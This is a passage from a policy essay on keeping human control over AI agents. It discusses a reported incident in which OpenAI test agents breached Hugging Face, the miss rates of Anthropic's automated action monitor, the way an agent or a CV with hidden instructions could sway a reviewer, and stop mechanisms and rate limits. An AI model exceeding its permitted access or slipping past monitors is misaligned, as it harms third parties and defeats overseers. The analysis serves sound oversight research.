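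So everybody knew which company to ask, but not what the law would require it to do. Security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is an offence only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Under Hawley's preferred rule, "if you break it, you pay for it", nobody would have to prove what the company knew.

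OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rules in effect give staff the clear authority that worked for the safety lead in the sepsis experiment.

### Loss of control or corporate conduct

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026). The panel stresses that no human directed the individual steps. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not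 estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it warns that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this moves blame from the company to the model. In their view the system "did exactly what it was built to do". OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left them without legitimate options and enforced its norms weakly, so the agents took harmful shortcuts. They think liability for corporate misconduct is reason enough to act, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already made a similar complaint in July, quoting the panel's earlier statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

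OpenAI's account gives the critics considerable support. The company ran the tests with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring it used elsewhere. It later found that the safeguards in its public products could make the models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Those findings benefit from hindsight, but they suggest that OpenAI had useful precautions available and didn't take them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly agrees. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked".

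The claim that the system did what it was built to do is harder to accept. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart and offline, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Tucker and colleagues have the better case on who should answer, because nothing in the panel's account excuses OpenAI. The panel is concerned with whether a careful company could stay in control, which also matters for liability. In its brief, the panel already identifies proving causation and defining reasonable care as difficulties in suing over advanced AI. If agents get better at hiding what they do, the records a court needs to settle either point will become less reliable. The critics themselves warn against reading an agent's written reasoning as a human confession, which adds to the problem because that reasoning was a large part of the evidence in this case.

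### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could test traceability by planting known errors in a working chain of agents run by several companies. Outside investigators would then try to find where each error began and who could have stopped it, using only the records that the law requires. With 200 planted errors, a success rate of 95 per cent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The researchers could repeat the test with shared logs, agent identities and enforced limits on authority. Varying the number of handovers from 3 to 20 would also show whether instructions disappear at a steady rate.

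If investigators found nearly every error using only the ordinary records, the existing principles would have passed a hard test. If they also needed the added measures, the result would support new duties on the companies or tighter limits set in advance. If they failed even with those measures, there would be a strong reason to stop agents from delegating decisions such as rejections.

The most useful evidence in the dispute over the July incident would come from companies that isolate tests, monitor them and act on the first warning. If their agents stay within bounds, corporate conduct explains most of what happened. If breaches continue anyway, the panel's worry is the more serious one. Nobody can make that comparison yet because, as the panel notes, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Companies would have to report their failures and near misses,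 including embarrassing ones, to a common body.

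## Whether people catch errors by checking all or some actions

Complete logs and a named owner help an employer once somebody has noticed a mistake. Most oversight rules rely on a person to notice mistakes by reviewing what the system did. The recruitment agent's three overseers can try to review all 40,000 applications a month, or only a sample. Either way, the protection depends on how often reviewers recognise a bad decision when they see one, which the rules rarely cover.

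### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 documents, mostly laws and bills, on how people should oversee the algorithms that public bodies use. The mildest restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone. Others let an algorithm advise as long as an official remains free to disagree. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that the official can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs other information.

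Green concludes that the great majority of research supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. People who have discretion to override a system tend to use it in the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the US often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. Police in London made the opposite mistake with facial recognition, judging its matches correct at three times the true rate. In some experiments, explaining the system's output, a popular remedy, made people trust wrong recommendations more.

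Checking the recruitment agent's work is difficult partly because the agent does some things better than the recruiters who are asked to check it, which is why their employer bought it.

Green also thinks weak oversight itself causes harm, because it makes a poor system look safe and shifts blame to the overseer. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

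Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing that it suits the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Under this rule, the employer would have to show that its three overseers catch misread diplomas before it switched the agent on. Article 14 requires the provider to make effective oversight possible, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether it happens. The approval stage is harder to apply to a private employer, which has no voters, though a regulator or a works council could perhaps review the case instead.

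The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion. Green mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the research results mixed. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when the AI was no better than the people but worsened them when the AI was better, which is discouraging for human oversight of very good systems. But these results concern overall performance, and an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents an occasional disaster.

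### Hits, misses and false alarms

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. For example, an overseer might never open a file because the agent marked it as routine. The bias also leads to errors of commission, in which people follow the system despite contrary evidence in front of them. The overseer might read the CV of the applicant who took parental leave and still confirm the rejection because the agent reports a weak reference. Studies that Green cites found that this bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Asking people for their own view before they see the system's seems to help more.

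*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the overseer's task with signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Each file the overseer reads has one of four outcomes.

| | She objects | She lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decision is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The agent's decision is right | False alarm | Correct pass |

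Signal detection theory separates an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell bad decisions from good ones, from her response bias, which is how readily she objects given what she sees. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that make errors harder to notice, including badly designed screens, too little time, and lapses in attention, motivation or training. Langer and colleagues point out that detecting unfairness also requires somebody to choose a standard of fairness first. An overseer who expects equal interview rates for every group will object to different decisions than one who expects equally qualified applicants to be treated equally.

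Suppose an overseer catches 60 per cent of bad decisions and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good ones. In the usual version of the theory, the evidence for good and bad decisions follows two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity is the distance between their centres, here about 1.9 standard deviations. If managers complain about needless queries, she may become more reluctant to object, until she objects to only 1 per cent of good decisions. She would then catch only about 33 per cent of bad ones, although she can tell good from bad as well as before.

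She will probably face such complaints, because serious errors are rare. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful, then 10,000 files contain 10 harmful decisions. She catches six of them but also objects to about 500 sound decisions, so nearly 99 per cent of her objections are mistaken.

### How people review agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think agents make these problems worse. The user has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, following a long plan and reading more material than anyone could absorb. As she does less of the underlying work, she also loses the skill to judge it, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers count approvals as successes and train on them, so that a tired overseer's approvals reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim.

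The paper argues for a position and reviews earlier research but reports no new experiment. The evidence for fatigue is good, but the evidence that overseeing agents for months wears down a person's judgement is weaker, since much of it comes from studies of older automation and chatbots, and from people's own reports.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. They checked the results afterwards, mostly with shortcuts: they assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer insisted on reading and approving every line. Another said "I reviewed every line and they looked legit" about a feature he had shipped in a programming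 language he had not known a month earlier.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company, and the study didn't measure how many errors anyone missed. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to check than a month of hiring.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent by August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience.

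A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent of all requests. To find out whether reviewers read the requests, somebody has to plant one that they should refuse.

Anthropic had a research vendor test this with 1,053 paid testers, who were asked to approve or refuse a series of requests. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

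Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces the requests, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on somebody else's code and had nothing of their own to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and the command was meant to be obvious. Even if people were three times as careful with their own work, they would miss most such commands.

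The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented. That suggests people engage more with a few large choices than with hundreds of small ones, although users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger.

### What a random sample can find

The employer could ask its overseers to read fewer files with more care. Suppose a share *p* of the agent's decisions is harmful, and a reviewer who opens a harmful one recognises it with probability *d*. A random check then finds harm with probability *pd*, and fails to with probability 1 − *pd*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one harmful decision is therefore

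1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose one decision in 1,000 is harmful, so that *p* is 0.001 and 40 applicants a month suffer. Suppose also that overseers recognise 60 per cent of the harmful decisions they check, so that *d* is 0.6, which is generous by the standard of the coding study. With 500 checks a month, the chance of finding at least one of the 40 is 1 − 0.9994<sup>500</sup>, or about 26 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 5,000 checks. If the overseers recognised only 13.6 per cent of harmful decisions, as the testers did, the chance with 500 checks would be 7 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 22,000 checks.

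Because *pd* is so small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *d*. The three overseers have 480 hours a month, enough to read 2,000 files at about 14 minutes each or 5,000 at just under six. Reading 5,000 helps only if the share of errors they recognise in the files they open stays above 40 per cent of the share they recognise at the slower pace.

If reviewers find no harm in 500 checks, the employer can be 95 per cent confident only that the harmful share is below about 1 per cent, or 400 people out of 40,000. That limit is the value of *p* at which (1 − 0.6*p*)<sup>500</sup> falls to 0.05. The employer could truthfully announce that it had checked 500 decisions and found no mistakes in a month when the agent wrongly rejected nearly 400 applicants. With reviewers as inattentive as the testers, the limit rises to 4.4 per cent, or about 1,750 people.

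Checking a sample of files is more likely to show that the agent makes harmful decisions than to catch the one that harms a particular applicant. When the overseers check 500 of 40,000 files, each file has a 1.25 per cent chance of being checked. If the agent has wronged an applicant, the chance that a reviewer opens her file and sees the error is 0.75 per cent. Over a year, the overseers would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful decision, but on average they would find fewer than four of the 480 harmful decisions.

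Sampling therefore protects applicants as a group more than it protects each applicant. Finding one mistake can lead the software company to correct the agent, which benefits later applicants. Factories check light bulbs this way without objection, but each applicant has a claim to a fair hearing.

### Looking where errors are likely

The overseers are much more likely to find a harmful decision with the same 500 checks if they know where to look. Suppose 4,000 of the applications involve career breaks or unfamiliar qualifications, and these contain 30 of the 40 harmful decisions. If the overseers use 400 checks on this group and 100 on the rest, their chance of finding at least one harmful decision rises from 26 to 84 per cent.

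They shouldn't use all 500 checks there, because they may be wrong about where the errors are. If all 40 harmful decisions were among the supposedly safe files, the chance would drop to about 6 per cent, and without the last 100 checks it would be zero. To estimate the overall error rate, the staff also have to weight their findings, because each file they check stands for 10 files in the risky group and 360 in the other.

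The table compares these samples with reading everything, for a month with 40 harmful decisions. The last two rows use the testers' detection rates, which may not apply to recruitment.

| Files read | Share of harmful decisions recognised when read | Expected number found | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 60% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 500 weighted by risk | 60% | 1.8 | 84% |
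| 2,000 at random | 60% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 5,000 at random | 60% | 3 | 95% |
| All 40,000 | 13.6% | 5.4 | Over 99% |
| All 40,000, by tired reviewers | 5% | 2 | 87% |

Reviewing every action reveals a problem more reliably than checking a small random sample, even when the reviewers are poor at spotting errors. But it still leaves at least 34 of the 40 applicants with a wrong decision, which a person has now officially approved. Five hundred well-chosen checks find nearly as many errors as tired reviewers find in 40,000, with a small fraction of the work.

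Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose the agent works in 200 sessions of 200 applications each, and all 40 harmful decisions happen in the one session where it misread a diploma. With 500 checks, overseers who read whole sessions for convenience get through two or three, and have only about a 1 per cent chance of choosing the bad one. If they check two or three applications from every session instead, their chance of finding an error rises to roughly 26 per cent. Once they find one, reading the rest of that session would turn up most of the others, which wouldn't happen if the errors were scattered.

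A reviewer can also consistently miss certain types of error, and checking more files does not fix this. A value of 0.6 for *d* might mean that she recognises any given error 60 per cent of the time, or that she always recognises six types of error in ten and never the other four. In the second case, if a month's errors are all of one type, her chance of finding any of them levels off at 60 per cent, however many files she reads. An employer whose overseers have never seen the foreign diploma would do better to bring in someone who has than to have them check more files.

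### Checks that come after the email

All these figures concern finding errors, not preventing them. EDPS (2025), guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, calls the period before an output takes effect the critical window, because a person can still intervene. Sampled review usually misses that window. With 500 random checks a month, the overseers need 1,667 checks on average to find their first harmful decision, which takes more than three months. By then the agent has harmed about 133 applicants.

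An overseer who finds a mistaken rejection within days might still be able to reconsider the applicant if the post is open, but she cannot take back a confidential reference that the agent sent to the wrong company. The employer could hold the sampled rejections until someone has read them, but this protects only the 500 people in the sample, and the other 39,500 decisions go out unread.

Baum and colleagues propose setting limits beforehand, which works well alongside sampling because checking a sample of actions can reveal that a limit is missing. When an action can't be undone, though, checking it afterwards can only help people prevent similar harm in the future.

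### Whether sampling satisfies Article 14

Article 14 neither mentions sampling nor rules it out, and it requires people to check every result only when a system makes biometric matches. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, and checking a sample lets them do that reasonably well, especially alongside a screen that shows trends. Sampling fits less well with the requirement that they be able to override decisions. They can reverse any of the 40,000 decisions, so the provider meets the requirement in paragraph 4, but they will never learn whether any of the 39,500 they don't check should be reversed.

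Paragraph 2 sets the hardest test, requiring oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to people's fundamental rights. Random sampling gives a 26 per cent chance of noticing a problem, while spending the same hours on the riskiest files would give 84 per cent, so it is difficult to argue that random sampling minimises risk. A regulator could reasonably conclude that it falls short wherever a sample weighted towards risky files would take no more time. Even a weighted sample would do little to prevent harm unless the agent held the riskiest rejections until a person had seen them.

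EDPS counts oversight as meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and not if it is a formality. To judge its oversight by that standard, the employer would need to know what share of errors its reviewers catch, not just how many files they read or how many overseers there are.

Sampling does little to help the employer under the GDPR. If a person reads 500 files, the other 39,500 decisions probably remain solely automated. Calling the whole process "human in the loop" would be humanwashing, Wilson and colleagues' term for using such phrases to make a system look better than it is.

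### AI systems as first reviewers

An AI system can read every file before the decision takes effect. In the study where people refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent, and its block rate stayed steady in long sessions. Inside the company, the check also stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload to the proper drive had failed.

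According to the earlier post on how Anthropic built the check, a language model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on each risky type of action, erring on the side of blocking. In tests, this stage missed 6.6 per cent of real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. The same model then reconsiders whatever it flagged, reasoning step by step. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of the real cases. An AI reviewer therefore faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a person does.

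If a similar reviewer screened the recruitment agent's decisions with the same error rates, it would flag about 33 of the 40 harmful decisions and 160 sound ones. The overseers would then have 193 files to read instead of 40,000, and could spend more than two hours on each. If they recognised 60 per cent of the harmful decisions flagged, they would correct about 20 before any email went out, far more than under any human sampling scheme in the table. They would also have more reason to stay alert, because one file in six would be harmful.

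This is a strong case for using AI reviewers, but the figures come from coding and could be much worse in hiring. Even in coding, the 17 per cent is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Similarly, a reviewer in recruitment might identify a harsh rule about career breaks but assume that the employer wanted it.

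People also catch few of the errors the AI reviewer misses. In Anthropic's study, people stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some errors are hard for everyone to see. Mistakes could overlap even more if the recruitment agent and its reviewer ran on the same language model, since both might misread the same diploma.

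An agent might also persuade its reviewer. Anthropic guards against this by leaving the agent's explanations out of the check, which covers only what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do. That works for a command to delete files. But a reviewer checking an agent's rejections of job applicants needs to see the CV, where an applicant can hide instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

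Outsiders may also have little evidence for checking a company's safety claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

Article 14 calls for oversight by people, so an AI reviewer can support the three overseers but cannot replace them. They would have to sample the decisions it passes as well as read the ones it stops, or they would miss the errors it misses. The employer should also make sure that its human reviewers do not hand their work to AI. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, relays a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading.

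### A trial with planted errors

Evidence is lacking on how often overseers catch an agent's errors in ordinary work, with real workloads and error rates. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest measuring this by planting known errors in an agent's output and seeing whether the reviewer notices. In recruitment, researchers could add invented applicants for whom the right decision is known, so that no real applicant would lose a job because of the experiment.

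The researchers would randomly assign overseers to four groups. The first would approve every rejection before it went out, the second would check a random sample, the third a sample weighted by risk, and the fourth only the rejections an AI reviewer had flagged. For comparison, the agent would also run with no reviewers, since people can make decisions worse. The researchers would count hits and false alarms, and record whether each correction came before or after the email was sent.

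Such a trial would require a lot of reading because errors are rare. To distinguish reliably between catching 60 per cent of errors and catching 70 per cent, each group would need to read about 360 planted errors. At one error per 1,000 files and five minutes a file, that means 360,000 files and 30,000 hours of reading per group. Planting an error in every 50 files would cut the work by 95 per cent, but reviewers who keep finding errors probably stay more alert than those who almost never do, so the trial would overstate how many errors reviewers catch when errors are rare.

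A smaller trial could measure that effect directly by giving one group files with frequent errors and another group files with errors at the real rate. About 42 planted errors in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 60 to 30 per cent in the share of errors caught. To reach 42 errors, the group working at the real rate would have to read roughly as many files as the employer receives in a month.

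The overseers would have to know that a trial was under way, though not which files were false. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that this kind of testing is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Reporting only group results to the employer would reduce this risk. It would also focus attention on how the checking is arranged, which the employer can change, rather than on an overseer who missed an error after hours of checking.

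Having a person approve each rejection would be worthwhile if overseers several hours into a shift still caught most planted errors before the rejection emails went out, with errors planted as often as they really occur. If overseers caught most errors only when an AI reviewer had picked out the files to check, regulators should ask employers to use that arrangement and prove its miss rate. If overseers caught one in seven, as the coding testers did, a law requiring human approval of every rejection would mostly let employers blame the overseer for mistakes.

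## What human control means when action outpaces review

An employer that reviews a sample of its agent's actions can learn that the agent makes harmful decisions, but usually only after the agent has acted. The employer might therefore give up reviewing actions and rely on limits set in advance and the power to stop the agent when something goes wrong. Whether that is enough depends on how much the agent can do before it stops.

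### How much an agent does before it stops

An agent's exposure is the number of actions it takes between the start of a fault and the moment it halts:

exposure = actions per second × (seconds to detect + seconds to decide + seconds to halt)

Suppose a fault makes the recruitment agent send 10 messages a second. An alarm goes off after 30 seconds, the overseer on duty takes 90 seconds to decide, and the agent takes 5 seconds to halt. In those 125 seconds it sends 1,250 messages, 900 of them while the overseer is deciding and 50 while the agent is halting. Letting her stop the agent first and investigate afterwards would therefore help far more than making the stop button work instantly.

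To limit the exposure to 50 messages with the same response time, the employer would have to cap the agent at 50 ÷ 125 = 0.4 messages a second. Without the cap, software would have to detect the fault and halt the agent within five seconds, which leaves no time for a person to decide. The cap would barely restrict the agent's normal work, since it allows 1,440 messages an hour and the agent normally handles about 55 applications.

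But the cap would do nothing about the misread diploma, because that error doesn't change the agent's pace. Nobody detects it until Monday, after about 70 people have received a mistaken rejection. A cap low enough to keep the weekend total to 50 decisions would allow fewer than one an hour. A stop with a rate cap therefore works well against a sudden flood of actions but badly against a few wrong decisions made at the normal pace.

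### Why a stop needs a safe state

Halting an agent prevents its next action but can leave the current task half done. Suppose the agent is moving 12 interviews to another day, and an overseer halts it after it has cancelled the old appointments but before it has booked the new ones. The applicants now have no interviews, and would have been better off if the agent had run for another minute. Article 14's stop clause requires a halt "in a safe state", which here means that every applicant still has an appointment. The software company could ensure this by making the agent book each new slot before it cancels the old one, so that a halt between the two steps would leave only a harmless duplicate.

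The stop also has to reach the subagents. If the outside firm's reference checker sends a request every five seconds and keeps running for ten minutes after the main agent halts, it will write to another 120 former employers, whose replies will go to an agent that no longer reads them. A delegation chain's exposure is the sum of what all its agents do, and each may take a different time to halt.

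How much the staff can repair afterwards depends on the kind of action.

| Kind of action | Recruitment example | What staff can do after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible: people can restore the earlier state exactly | Changing an applicant's status in the database | Change it back |
| Compensable: the effect remains, but a later action can make up for it | Booking an interview at the wrong time | Apologise and rebook, though she may already have taken a day off work |
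| Irreversible: nothing adequately makes up for it | Sending a confidential reference to the wrong company | Ask the recipient to delete it, without knowing who has read it |

*Task-State Governance* (2026), which designs controls for agents that operate ordinary screens, uses the same three classes and warns against an "illusion of complete reversibility". *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context, the text it works from, back to an earlier point, but can only partly roll back the outside world. An overseer could easily restore the agent to its state on Friday afternoon and forget that the emails it sent over the weekend are still in people's inboxes.

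Developers usually have to prepare a way to undo an action before an agent takes it. In the system that *CoAgent* (2026) describes, each tool saves what a reversal would need before it acts, and has a separate script for reversing the action. Without the saved copy, a deleted database could not be restored. External emails and payments cannot be recalled even with preparation, so the system holds them back until every agent ahead in the order has committed its work. *POLAR* (2026) describes other systems that reverse an agent's completed steps after a failure, but criticizes them because people can audit the rollbacks only after they have run.

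Undoing an action can do damage. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of restoring a saved file, which can erase a colleague's later work. It also notes that an action that can be compensated for may still harm people before any compensation arrives. The paper sorts actions into five classes by how well people can recover from them, and by default its software asks for approval in all but the two safest classes.

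An action's class can also change over time. A mistaken rejection is compensable only until someone else signs the contract, so stopping the agent on Monday morning could be soon enough for one applicant but too late for another.

### What EU law requires of trading algorithms

Financial regulators accepted long ago that nobody can review every order a computer sends. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, sets requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), numbered 2017/589, gives the details. It requires firms to test a trading algorithm unless a person carries out the algorithm's orders by hand.

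Before an algorithm trades, the firm must test it away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and its trading venues. Every year, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

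Once the algorithm is running, automatic checks block orders that are unusually large or priced outside set limits, and cap the number of messages. Another control disables the system after a strategy has run a preset number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Staff also monitor trading in real time, with alerts that must appear within five seconds of the event.

If all this fails, the firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets regulator, considers this essential, particularly when an algorithm behaves unexpectedly. The kill function doesn't reverse completed trades. To reach the trading equivalent of a safe state, the firm must also be able to shut the algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and it needs a plan for its remaining orders and positions.

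### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital had limits on some of its trading, but had not connected them to anything that could stop its order router. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the result. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signalled to this code that an order was complete, without retesting the code. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth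 server began sending orders without counting how many shares it had already traded.

While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's router made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The firm lost over $460 million.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the fault. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so the technology team tried to repair it while it was still trading. The team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too. In terms of the exposure formula, Knight lost most of its time deciding what to do, and its decision to remove the new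 software increased the rate.

The unwanted trades accumulated in an account whose $2 million limit did not block orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unintended positions, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic $2 million limit would have tripped in under a second. For faults this fast, a modest software-enforced limit is much more useful than a person with the power to stop the system.

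The case also shows that a firm can wrongly judge itself compliant. The US rule requiring such controls already applied to Knight. Its compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate believing that it did. Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). Providers of recruitment systems will also assess their own compliance under the AI Act, so a faulty stop procedure could pass their assessment and go unnoticed until someone needs it.

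### Automated driving rules in 2026

At 30 km/h, a car covers about a kilometre in 125 seconds. A remote overseer who needed that long to stop it would be too slow to protect a pedestrian, so the car has to stop itself.

The EU already regulates a simple case, cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted in March, lifts a cap of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type if the system meets extra safety requirements. The car may not exceed 30 km/h while parking itself, and the system may operate only in the conditions the manufacturer designed it for. If the system recognises damage or misuse, it must go directly to a "minimal risk condition", essentially a stable stop. Tests must show that people can override it, including from outside the car. The manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting these requirements,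 even if another company operates the system.

In June, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will need audited safety management, continuous monitoring and a data recorder in each vehicle, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. One of the new texts, draft Regulation No. 185, can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of a UN notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). A companion text applies only through each country's own rules (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). US federal guidance is still voluntary, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that regulators will take comments on an update until July 2027.

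A safe stop for a driverless vehicle has proved hard to specify. Under the guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up stationary with its parking brake on, but it could be in a traffic lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, says a driverless vehicle must aim for a safe location when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. Another SAE proposal, *ADS* (2026), notes that the regulatory text neither defines an unsafe stopping place nor requires manufacturers to report a stop in one. An agent's safe state will probably be harder to define, since it may involve many people's unfinished work rather than one vehicle's position.

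### What carries over to agents

Trading limits work well because a faulty algorithm usually affects numbers that a firm already tracks, such as prices, orders and positions. The recruitment agent's errors may not affect any such number. A firm can detect a surge in rejections by counting them, but it cannot tell from the count whether 70 rejections were fair.

Exchanges also have circuit breakers that pause trading for every firm, but nobody can pause email for everyone. The employer could get similar control over its own agent by sending all the agent's messages through one server that it controls. Pausing that server would not stop the outside firm's reference checker, which sends its requests from the firm's own server, unless the contract required the firm to use the employer's.

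A self-parking car has a defined area of operation. The recruitment agent could have a similar limit if the employer let it decide alone only on qualifications for which the software company has tested it. An agent that browses the web and takes on whatever tasks come up has no such boundary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't fill this gap. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it lists loss of control as a systemic risk but does not discuss emergency stops at the level of the model.

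Perhaps the most important difference is who a loose limit harms. Knight lost its own money, which gives every other broker a strong reason to set tight limits. When the recruitment agent goes wrong, most of the harm falls on applicants, so a regulator has more reason to check the employer's limits than to trust the employer's self-interest.

Some people working on compliance draw the opposite lesson from finance. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a Commission-hosted site, Remy Wehrung argues that regulators don't review every keystroke in a bank, and that they should ask why an agent received its authority rather than review its every action. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for checking agents' actions, replies that banks do score every transaction automatically and pass a small fraction to people. Neither speaks for a regulator, but Sirkkavaara's description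 is closer to the trading rules, under which software checks every order against limits that people have set. *Article 14 at runtime* also warns that individually harmless actions, such as reading, exporting and deleting data, can together amount to theft. A limit on single actions would miss this, which is one reason the trading rules apply price limits over a period as well as to each order.

### Delays, caps and approvals

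An employer can slow the agent down, limit how much it does, or require approval for irreversible actions. The table applies these measures to the weekend of the misread diploma, on the assumption that nearly all applications are rejected and 2 per cent of applicants have the diploma.

| Measure | People with the diploma who get a mistaken rejection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button alone | About 70 | None until someone uses it |
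| Cap of 0.4 messages a second | About 70 | Almost none |
| Shutdown after 500 rejections, until staff restart the agent | About 10 | About 3,000 applications wait until Monday |
| 72-hour hold on every rejection | None, if staff notice the pattern on Monday | Every rejected applicant waits three more days |
| Human approval of every rejection | About 28, if reviewers spot 60 per cent of errors | About 21 full-time reviewers |

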